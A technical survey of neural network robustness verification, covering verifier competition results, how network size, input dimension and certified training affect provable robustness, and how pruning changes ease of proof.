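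All 13 tools ran on Amazon servers of similar cost. Ten used a machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a GPU with 24 GB of its own. The other three used 64 virtual processors and no GPU. An engineer would run the verification on a server before deployment, so the microcontroller's memory doesn't limit it.

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Instances solved | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
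| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant.

The organisers' count of incorrect answers includes both false certificates and missing or invalid counterexamples, which lose a tool points but would not lead anyone to trust a non-robust network. Agate, the tool in last place, accounts for 955 of them, and its developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Even so, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer, so an engineer has some reason to check a result with a second verifier.

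A false proof can also go unnoticed, because the organisers reject a proof only when another tool finds a counterexample that passes their check. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, addresses this by including counterexamples that the usual attacks rarely find. For 2026 the organisers also stopped accepting counterexamples slightly outside the permitted input region, since under the old rule a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct.

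### Network size and solve rates

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks supply 186 of the instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. CORA solved 184, and NeuralSAT and nnenum solved 183 each. PyRAT took less than four seconds on nearly all of them, although one took 25 seconds. When researchers first verified these properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The networks are the same, so the speedup came from better verifiers and faster hardware.

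Solve rates on the other benchmarks do not simply fall as networks grow:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| SAT ReLU | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
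| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35% |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000–1.5 million | 4,000 | 150 | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% | 79% | 59.5% |
| CNN-7 with certified training | 17 million or more | 3,072 or more | 60 | 63.3% | 55% | 26.7% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |

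These percentages don't fairly test the effect of size, because the benchmark designers chose instances in different ways. For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, they removed properties that a basic version of CROWN could prove. The CNN-7 benchmark deliberately includes 18 properties that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. By contrast, some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of that very large network nearly constant.

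SuperSimple, a basic tool that never splits a problem into cases, solved 149 of the 150 malware classifier instances but only 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. The malware classifiers were easier for it even though they are larger and have about 800 times as many inputs.

Four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances. This is consistent with NP-completeness, since a formula with 100 variables is small for modern 3-SAT solvers, and Manino designed the benchmark to catch wrong answers. Other tools did much worse. nnenum proved all 139 provable ACAS Xu properties but only 3 of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas, and NNV proved 130 of the ACAS Xu properties but none of the formulas. The SAT ReLU networks have a single hidden layer, and many are smaller than the ACAS Xu networks.

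On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT proved all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123, although ACT finished only tenth overall. The benchmark's creators had removed the inputs on which their attack succeeded, and they warn that the remaining instances may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score here needs independent confirmation.

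### Making neurons stable or unstable

Researchers have tested the effect of unstable neurons directly, in both directions. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to have fewer of them. Since the bounds l and u of an unstable ReLU have a negative product, they added a penalty for each ReLU during training:

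−tanh(1 + l·u).

When the bounds on a ReLU's input are l = −2 and u = 2, the penalty is about +1.0, and when they are l = 0.2 and u = 1.8, it is about −0.9. Minimising the penalty pushes both bounds to the same side of zero. This made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the gain from making the weights sparser. The speed-up did not come from a smaller network, since the penalty leaves the architecture unchanged. Too strong a penalty can reduce accuracy, because a ReLU that never switches for any input acts as a linear function.

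Relusplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, does the opposite. It takes a network and a property and produces an equivalent network on which the property is harder to prove, by making stable neurons unstable. The two-neuron network from the previous section can show how this is possible. In the moved box, z₁ lies in [0.2, 1.8], so its ReLU is always on and h₁ = z₁. The same value can be written as

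h₁ = 1 + max(0, z₁ − 1) − max(0, 1 − z₁).

The function hasn't changed, but one stable ReLU has become two unstable ones. Before the rewrite, linear relaxation found the exact maximum of h₁ + h₂, which is 2.8. Afterward, its best bound is 3.2, so for any c between 2.8 and 3.2 the verifier has to split a network that it could previously verify in one pass.

The competition included 120 Relusplitter instances. They appear to come in groups of six, an original followed by five rewrites, and the running times in seconds for one such group show how differently the tools respond:

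| Tool | Original | Rewrite 1 | Rewrite 2 | Rewrite 3 | Rewrite 4 | Rewrite 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Vibecheck | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.36 | 3.42 | 3.41 | 3.42 |
| PyRAT | 2.01 | 3.70 | 7.00 | 18.1 | 99.8 | 60.5 |
| NeuralSAT | 10.9 | 24.7 | 36.5 | 71.3 | 101 | 113 |

In another group, PyRAT solved the original network in two seconds but none of its five rewrites. In several others, it hardly slowed down. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, while PyRAT solved 94, even though the rewritten networks had three times the usual time limit. The number of unstable neurons therefore strongly affects how long some verifiers take, but a good verifier can avoid much of the extra work.

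### Radius and training

For a fixed network and input, a larger ε can only widen the range of each neuron, so it never makes an unstable neuron stable. The cost of a decision doesn't rise steadily with ε, however. In the two-neuron network centred on (0, 0), the exact maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 2ε and the linear bound is 3ε. With c = 2.1, this gives three ranges:

- Below ε = 0.7, linear relaxation proves robustness without splitting.
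- Between 0.7 and 1.05, the network is robust but the proof needs case splits.
- Above 1.05, the point (ε, 0) is a counterexample, which a single run of the network confirms.

Both neurons are unstable throughout, so their number doesn't explain the difference. Verification is hard when the true margin is positive but smaller than the relaxation's error. The ACAS Xu times are consistent with this, since Vibecheck usually found a counterexample in about one second and needed three to five seconds for a proof.

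Verification can be easier at a larger ε when the networks differ. Ladner and colleagues tested two CNN-7 classifiers with certified training on CIFAR-10, each on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN timed out on 658 images for the first classifier at ε = 2/255 and on 134 for the second at ε = 8/255. The second had been trained for the larger radius, which probably left it with fewer unstable neurons and tighter bounds. It was also much less accurate, with a clean accuracy of 57.2% compared with 83.5% for the first.

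### Input dimension

The number of inputs limits how many on/off patterns can really occur. Each ReLU in the first layer switches along a flat boundary through the input space, and n such boundaries cut a d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a first layer of 50 ReLUs, that is 1,276 patterns with two inputs and about 2.4 million with five. With 50 or more inputs, all 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 10¹⁵, are possible. Later layers cut the regions further, but with few inputs and layers the total still grows polynomially with the width.

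The competition results suggest that the number of inputs can matter more than network size in making a network harder to verify. One benchmark uses networks with two inputs and between 17,000 and 67 million parameters, and five tools solved all 32 instances. The sentence classifiers have 30 inputs but only 128 ReLUs, fewer than half as many as ACAS Xu. CORA solved 98.9% of the ACAS Xu instances and 83.1% of the sentence classifier instances, although the latter also had a shorter time limit of 20 seconds.

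A network with few inputs can still be hard to verify if the property covers a large region. The 275-parameter network in the table comes from a benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor under neural control. Its properties cover ring-shaped regions of the state space instead of a small box around one input. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties within the time limit of about half a minute, while PyRAT proved none. Since the network is tiny, some of that gap may come from how well each tool handles this kind of property.

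### Depth and search order

Depth can make verification harder because each layer's bounds depend on those of the layer before, so overestimates can accumulate. The evidence is mixed. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the search trees that α,β-CROWN built for five image classifiers. The deeper of two digit classifiers had a much larger tree, with a size of 2,535 compared with 163. But among three CIFAR-10 classifiers, the deeper one had the smallest tree, with a size of 366 compared with 896 for the basic version and 877 for a wider one. The networks also differ in their weights and test problems, so these figures don't isolate the effect of depth.

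The order of the search also affects verification time. Along each path of the tree, the lower bound on the margin tends to rise as the verifier splits more neurons, and the path is proved once the bound passes zero. An ordinary verifier computes the bound after every split. Ren and colleagues instead split several neurons at once, then search for the point where the bound first becomes positive. On 500 problems, this reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%. The method works best when the bound rises steadily, which it did on at least 97% of paths in four of the five networks but only 72% in the deeper digit classifier.

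## How network size affects certified accuracy

How many certificates a network loses when an engineer halves its size to fit it into flash memory depends at least as much on training as on size. Networks with ordinary training are usually too hard to certify at useful radii, so nearly all the evidence on size comes from certified training, which reduces a computed bound on the worst-case loss within the perturbation region, or an approximation to that bound.

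### Training on a bound

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy. If m₁, m₂, … are the margins over each rival class, the loss on one example is

ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …),

which is close to zero when all the margins are large. Robust training should use the smallest margins anywhere in the perturbation region, but finding them exactly is as hard as verification. IBP training instead computes a lower bound on each margin by interval bound propagation and puts those bounds into the formula. The result is never below the worst loss in the region.

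Training on the loose bounds lowers accuracy because it changes the weights partly to correct errors in the bounds. Take the two-neuron network from the earlier section with c = 3, so that its margin is 3 − h₁ − h₂, and again use the input (0, 0) and ε = 1. The true worst margin is 1, but IBP gives a lower bound of −1. The IBP loss is therefore 1.31, about four times the true worst loss of 0.31.

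Two newer losses reduce the problem by giving up the guarantee during training. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR, which bounds the margins over a smaller box. An attack first looks for a point with a high loss. IBP then runs on a box of radius λε around that point, shifted if necessary to stay inside the region. Setting λ = 1 gives IBP training, and λ = 0 gives adversarial training, which uses only the points that the attack finds. MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, keeps the full box but reduces its weight:

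loss = (1 − α) × (loss at the attack's point) + α × (IBP loss).

If the attack finds the worst point (1, 0), the losses for the two-neuron network are:

| Training method | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 0.31 |
| SABR with λ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| MTL-IBP with α = 0.25 | 1 and −1, weighted | 0.56 |
| IBP | −1 | 1.31 |

SABR's small box is centred at (0.75, 0) with radius 0.25. Both neurons stay on throughout the box, and IBP bounds h₁ + h₂ by 2.5, so the margin is at least 0.5.

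SABR and MTL-IBP can both underestimate the worst loss, because the attack may miss the worst point. The certificates remain sound, since a separate verifier produces them after training. For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured 79.2% clean accuracy and 62.8% certified accuracy with SABR, compared with 67.9% and 55.9% with IBP.

Training on bounds from the start tends to be unstable, so Müller and colleagues began with one epoch of ordinary training and then raised ε from zero to its final value over 80 epochs. A CIFAR-10 run took about seven hours on one consumer graphics card. At ε = 2/255, their classifier withstood an attack on 65.8% of the test images, and their verifier certified 62.6%. At ε = 8/255, the figures were 35.7% and 35.3%, so a perfect verifier could have added less than half a percentage point.

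### How width and depth affect the bounds

Mao and colleagues analysed how tightness, the size of the exact output box divided by the size of IBP's, depends on width and depth. They started with networks without ReLUs, for which the exact box is easy to compute, and then tested the predictions on ReLU networks. They also checked their proofs by computer, using the proof language Lean.

Suppose a network has two layers of random weights and d hidden units. The effect of one input on one output is a sum of d products, one for each hidden unit. Positive and negative products partly cancel, so the typical size of the sum grows only as √d. IBP takes the absolute value of every product before adding, so its sum grows as d. Tightness is the ratio of the two, which is about

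√(π / 2d) ≈ 1.25/√d.

That gives 0.18 for 50 hidden units and 0.056 for 500. (For a two-layer ReLU network, the value is about 1.4 times as high when d is large.)

Tightness falls much faster with depth. For L layers, it is at most the two-layer value raised to the power L/2, with the exponent rounded down. A linear network with the shape of the collision-avoidance networks has seven layers of weights and 50 units in each hidden layer, so its tightness before training is at most 0.18³, or about 0.0055. IBP's output box is then at least 180 times too wide. With 500 units per layer, it would be at least 5,700 times too wide. Rescaling the random weights doesn't help, because it scales IBP's box and the tightest possible box by the same factor.

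IBP training makes the bounds tighter, but they are exact only under strict conditions. In a two-layer linear network, all the weight products that connect a given input to a given output must have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. If no weight is zero and one pixel raises the scores for both "cat" and "dog", then any other pixel that raises the score for "cat" must also raise the score for "dog". With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 input-output signs can be chosen freely. Mao and colleagues think this restriction is why IBP training reduces accuracy so much.

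Their measurements on a four-layer CIFAR-10 classifier at 2/255 fit that explanation:

| Training | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

IBP-R uses IBP bounds only as a weak penalty, and its figures come from earlier work. It had the best certified accuracy of the four even though its tightness was only 0.033, so a network with quite loose IBP bounds can still be certifiable if a stronger verifier does the final proof. At 8/255, IBP and SABR both certified about 31% of images and IBP-R about 28%, so high tightness seems more useful at larger radii.

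So far this favours small networks, but a layer can also be too narrow. Suppose the images have 3,072 values but vary in only 100 independent ways. A linear layer of 100 units can carry every image through without loss, but it can't do the same for boxes. If the 100 directions are random, rebuilding the image from those units gives an IBP box about 64 times as wide as the original, and even the smallest box containing every possible output is about 8 times as wide. A layer with 3,072 units could copy each input value unchanged, so the box would not grow.

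This argument concerns layers narrower than the input, so it applies much less to control networks such as those used for collision avoidance, whose hidden layers are ten times as wide as their input.

*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that IBP training of a two-layer ReLU network reaches zero robust training error with high probability, if the network is wide enough and the perturbation radius ε is small enough. Above a certain ε, the theorem gives no guarantee for any width. The largest permitted ε shrinks with the cube of the number of training examples, so for 50,000 images it is negligible compared with 2/255. The theorem shows that width can help, but not how wide a practical network should be.

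### Experiments with width and depth

Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers by IBP at ε = 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell. When they widened CNN-7 from half to 16 times its standard width, the share kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Both results are for training images, so they don't show how depth or width affects certified accuracy on new images.

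They compared fewer network sizes on test images. The table gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets. TinyImageNet is a set of 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Half width | Standard width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | – | 55.85% (67.93%) | 56.18% (68.06%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | – | 60.87% (78.43%) | 62.03% (80.46%) |
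| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | – | 62.84% (79.24%) | 63.28% (79.89%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | – | 34.17% (47.35%) | 33.98% (47.83%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | – | 34.12% (50.78%) | 34.95% (51.56%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 18.76% (24.47%) | 19.46% (25.33%) | 19.92% (25.40%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 20.54% (27.56%) | 21.21% (28.63%) | 21.36% (28.97%) |

Doubling the width raised certified accuracy in six of the seven rows, but the gains were small. Kaulen and colleagues disregard differences of up to 0.5 points, because that was the largest standard deviation they saw when they repeated training with three random seeds. By that rule, only the gains for IBP-R at 2/255 and SABR at 8/255 count.

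The half-width column is more relevant to compact networks. Halving the number of filters roughly halves the parameter count, since it halves the input to the large fully connected layer. On TinyImageNet, it lowered certified accuracy by about 0.7 points and clean accuracy by about one point. With SABR, the loss from halving was more than four times the gain from doubling, which suggests that further cuts would reduce accuracy progressively more. With IBP, the difference was smaller.

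### Comparing whole fronts

Each figure in the table comes from one choice of training settings, and different settings trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network in the comparison is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For each method and benchmark, an optimiser tried 300 combinations of settings, such as λ or α, the learning rate and the number of epochs over which ε rises. Fast incomplete verifiers scored each trial, and α,β-CROWN then verified a selection of the best networks.

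With standard-width CNN-7 and SABR at 2/255, this search found a network with 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy, compared with 79.2% and 62.8% in the original SABR result. Better settings added about 1.3 points of certified accuracy with no extra parameters, roughly three times what Mao and colleagues had gained by doubling the width. Some of the difference may come from the use of a different verifier. The search also used the test images to choose the settings, which is common in this field but inflates the results. Choosing on separate validation images gave worse fronts at 2/255 for every method.

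At a perturbation radius of 8/255, changing the training settings or method did not affect certified accuracy much. Well-tuned IBP training reached 35.4% and MTL-IBP reached 35.3%, although MTL-IBP's clean accuracy was about three percentage points higher. In the earlier experiments, doubling the width did not raise any network's certified accuracy above 35%.

Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search at 2/255 for other architectures, including a five-layer network, CNN-5, and a nine-layer one, CNN-9. When they merged the fronts, the wide CNN-7 had strong results throughout, but smaller networks also appeared:

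- For SABR, standard-width CNN-7 models made up more than half of the merged front, mostly at the end with higher certified accuracy.
- For MTL-IBP, the front included three standard CNN-7 models and one CNN-5.
- For CROWN-IBP, an older method that combines IBP with linear relaxation, it included one CNN-5.
- For plain IBP, it included one standard CNN-7, with results close to those of the wide models.

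They call this experiment preliminary. The verifier had 300 seconds per image instead of 1,000, which may favour smaller networks because their proofs tend to finish sooner. Still, the experiment weakens the earlier conclusion that wider networks are simply better.

It also gives some idea of the costs. The parameter and ReLU counts below follow from the published layer sizes:

| Network | Parameters | ReLUs | Time to search settings (SABR) | Average verification time (SABR) | Average verification time (IBP) |
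|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-5 | 4.3 million | 91,000 | 111 hours | 10.6 s | 2.2 s |
| Narrow CNN-7 | 8.5 million | 115,000 | 173 hours | 14.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Wide CNN-7 | 35.2 million | 459,000 | 400 hours | 21.4 s | 4.7 s |

The wide CNN-7 has eight times as many parameters as CNN-5, but verification took only about twice as long on average. The training method made a larger difference, since networks trained with SABR took four to six times as long to verify as those trained with IBP. These averages include runs that ended at the time limit, so they understate the time needed to finish every proof.

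### A wider network with fewer certificates

The previous section compared the timeouts of two CNN-7 classifiers from the 2026 competition. They belong to a set of six, all trained with MTL-IBP, with a standard and a wide CNN-7 for each of three settings. Ladner and colleagues report results for all six under the same 1,000-second limit. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest robust accuracy each network could have.

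| Dataset and ε | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
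| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

In the first pair, the wide network has 1.8 points more clean accuracy but 5.8 points less certified accuracy. The table doesn't establish that the wide network is less robust, because some of the images that timed out may be robust, and the two networks' ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap. Assuming that the same share of timed-out images is robust in both networks, the wide network is more robust only if that share exceeds 74%. The ranges in the other two pairs also overlap.

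The table shows that the wide network yielded fewer certificates at 2/255 within the time limit. For someone who needs finished proofs, this matters as much as a loss of robustness would. However, the table compares only one network per width, and the wide network's higher clean accuracy suggests that its training settings favoured clean accuracy more. A different α might have produced a wide network with more certificates.

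The standard-width network in the first row also has higher certified accuracy than the double-width SABR network in the older experiments (66.0% against 63.3%), and its clean accuracy is more than three points higher. Later training improvements have therefore raised accuracy more than the extra width did.

### Networks with a billion parameters

Very large networks can avoid this verification bottleneck if their design limits how fast the output can change. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant. If the margin changes by at most K for each unit of change in the input, a margin of m guarantees robustness up to a radius of m/K. Certifying an input then takes one ordinary prediction. For most networks, multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a K far too large to be useful, so designers build layers that preserve distances almost exactly.

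Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. Their networks use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and mix neighbouring parts of the image by shifting values sideways instead of applying filters. Their certificates use the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line length of the whole change, so the results are not comparable with the ℓ∞ figures above. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, an attacker could change one value of a CIFAR-10 image by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a level each.

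On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their one-billion-parameter network had a certified accuracy of 40.3% at a radius of 36/255, and the two-billion-parameter one had 41.2%. In a separate test on 400 of the classes at a radius of 1, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network, which multiplies the parameters by about 16, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers at a fixed width helped less. Going from 8 to 32 layers added 3.8 points, and going from 32 to 128 added only 0.6.

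The pattern was different on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images:

| Parameters | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

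Without extra data, the larger network had higher certified accuracy at the smallest radius but lower certified accuracy at the largest. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small dataset. Timeouts cannot explain it, because the certificates require no search. Adding images from a generative model raised certified accuracy by 6 to 12 points at the same network size, and the next increase in size then raised it at every radius.

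A network's design can also matter more than its size. On TinyImageNet, an older Lipschitz network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% of images at a radius of 36/255, while the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt certified 32.0%.

### Parameters, data and smoothness

A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gives one reason to expect robustness to need many parameters. Suppose a model with p parameters learns n examples with d inputs each, and fits the labels more closely than their random noise should allow. Its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of the order of

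√(nd/p).

A model needs about n parameters to fit n labels. It needs about nd parameters, where d is the input dimension, to fit them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with the data.

For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. Without its unknown constant factors, the formula gives 3 for CNN-7 and 107 for a network with 13,305 parameters. Only the ratio between these values is meaningful. A network 1,300 times smaller would have to be about 36 times steeper somewhere to fit the same noisy labels.

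The theorem assumes that the output varies smoothly with the weights and that the weights aren't extremely large. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which roughly means that any sufficiently smooth function takes almost the same value on nearly all of them. High-dimensional Gaussian data has this property. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that without isoperimetry, a parameter count proportional to n may be enough. It also extends the bounds to other norms, including ℓ∞, whereas Bubeck and Sellke cover only ℓ2.

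The law matters less for low-dimensional control tasks, mainly because d is small. With 5 inputs and the same 50,000 examples, nd is only 250,000, and the formula gives 4.3 for the 13,305-parameter network instead of 107. Fitting the data smoothly then takes about 5 times as many parameters as just fitting it, compared with 3,072 times for CIFAR-10. Isoperimetry is also a less useful assumption in five dimensions, where smooth functions can easily vary across the data. The labels may also contain little noise, for example when the network imitates a controller whose outputs a program can calculate.

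A different limit can apply when d is small. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a later bound showing that, for any data in a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of n^(1/d). For 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 1 with 3,072 inputs but 8.7 with five, again ignoring constant factors. Many points in few dimensions lie close together, so fitting noisy labels requires steep changes between neighbours. The bound doesn't depend on p, so adding parameters would not remove this limit, and cleaner labels or a looser fit would help more.

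All of these bounds allow a small network to be robust, because it can stay smooth by fitting its training data less closely. Certified training similarly trades clean accuracy for larger provable margins.

### Evidence for smaller networks

There is little experimental evidence for networks small enough to fit on a microcontroller. The smallest network in the comparison of fronts, CNN-5, has 4.3 million parameters and would need about twice the flash of the Cortex-M7 even at 8 bits per parameter. The depth experiments start at three layers, but the IBP certificates reported for them cover only training images.

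The four-layer classifier from the tightness measurements can also be compared with CNN-7, though not under controlled conditions. At 2/255, its certified accuracy was about 5 points below standard CNN-7's, whether it was trained with IBP or SABR. But with IBP-R, its published certified accuracy was 62.0%, about a point above standard CNN-7's and equal to the double-width version's. How much certified accuracy a smaller network loses may therefore depend heavily on the training method.

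Nobody seems to have published a similar sweep from about ten thousand to a million parameters, the range that matters most for embedded hardware. The results above are also a weak basis for extrapolating to that range. Around the size of CNN-7, halving or doubling the width changes certified accuracy by about a point or less, but a network a thousand times smaller may lack the capacity for the task. But a task with five inputs needs far less capacity than classifying photographs.

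An engineer can run such a sweep for a particular task by training several sizes, tuning each one and comparing the fronts. The sweep doesn't require very long verification runs. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, they still found most of the same best networks, and the total verification time for SABR at 2/255 fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. Since a short limit may favour smaller networks, the engineer should report the timeouts for each size alongside certified accuracy.

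## Pruning and the ease of proof

Engineers who need a small network often train a larger one and prune it. Pruning changes the function that the network computes, which may make the network more or less robust. It also changes how much of that robustness a verifier can prove in the time allowed. Both effects can change certified accuracy, so they can't be separated using certified accuracy alone. Measuring accuracy under attack as well helps to separate them, because it doesn't depend on the verifier.

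### What happens when a weight becomes zero

Because IBP uses the absolute values of the weights, setting a weight to zero can narrow a neuron's range but never widen it. A narrower range is less likely to include zero, so the neuron is more likely to be stable.

The two-neuron network from the section on proof methods shows both effects. It has z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and a margin of c − h₁ − h₂. In a box with centre (1, 0) and radius 0.6, z₁ and z₂ both range over [−0.2, 2.2], so both neurons are unstable. The table shows what happens when pruning removes x₂ from one or both neurons.

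| | Unpruned | x₂ removed from z₂ | x₂ removed from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable neurons | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Robust in fact if | c > 3.2 | c > 3.8 | c > 3.2 |
| Linear relaxation proves it if | c > 3.3 | c > 3.8 | c > 3.2 |
| IBP proves it if | c > 4.4 | c > 3.8 | c > 3.2 |

All three versions have the same margin, c − 2, at the centre. Removing one x₂ weight makes the network less robust because the remaining x₂ term is no longer cancelled, but it also makes IBP exact. With c = 4, the network gains an IBP certificate even though its worst-case margin drops from 0.8 to 0.2. With c = 3.5, it stops being robust. Removing the other x₂ weight as well restores the original worst-case margin, and IBP can now prove that margin in full.

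Pruning doesn't always stabilise a neuron. Removing x₁ from z₂ instead would leave −x₂, which ranges over [−0.6, 0.6], so the neuron would still be unstable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Linearity Grafting* that sparse weights don't necessarily lead to stable neurons, especially in convolutional networks.

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prove that zeroing weights never raises a certain upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The bound is the product of one matrix norm per layer, and each norm depends only on the absolute values of the weights. The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the example above, removing x₂ from z₂ lowers this bound from 2.83 to 2.45 but raises the network's true Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm from 2 to 2.24. The theorem also applies only if the remaining weights stay fixed, since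 further training can make them larger.

In control, the certificate limits how much reward a policy can lose when an adversary alters its observations. On three simulated robots, pruning improved certified robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of the original performance. Intermediate sparsity gave the best results, because pruning too much reduces the reward by more than the tighter bound saves.

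### Whole neurons and scattered weights

Unstructured pruning keeps every neuron, so a mixed-integer encoding of the pruned network has about as many variables and constraints as before, though the constraints have fewer terms. Removing a neuron deletes its binary variable, its constraints and all its incoming and outgoing weights.

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches on fully connected classifiers for 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and of clothing. The smaller network had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons, and the larger had 128, 64 and 32. They used three tools: Marabou, which is built on a logic solver; MIPVerify, which uses the mixed-integer encoding; and ERAN, which combines relaxation with a mixed-integer solver. Each tool had ten minutes per problem at ε = 0.1, about 25 brightness levels.

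To prune weights, they removed the smallest ones and then fine-tuned the network. To prune neurons, they used batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input by a learned factor γ. A penalty during training pushed many of these factors towards zero, and they removed the neurons with the smallest γ before fine-tuning. The table gives the number of digit problems solved by either a proof or a counterexample.

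| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Clean accuracy | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, unpruned | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| 50% of neurons removed | 55 | 27,804 | 97.5% | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| 75% of neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| Larger, unpruned | 224 | 110,912 | 98.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
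| 90% of weights removed | 224 | 11,091 | 98.5% | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of neurons removed | 111 | 48,514 | 98.4% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% of neurons removed | 44 | 19,256 | 96.3% | 18 | 14 | 19 |

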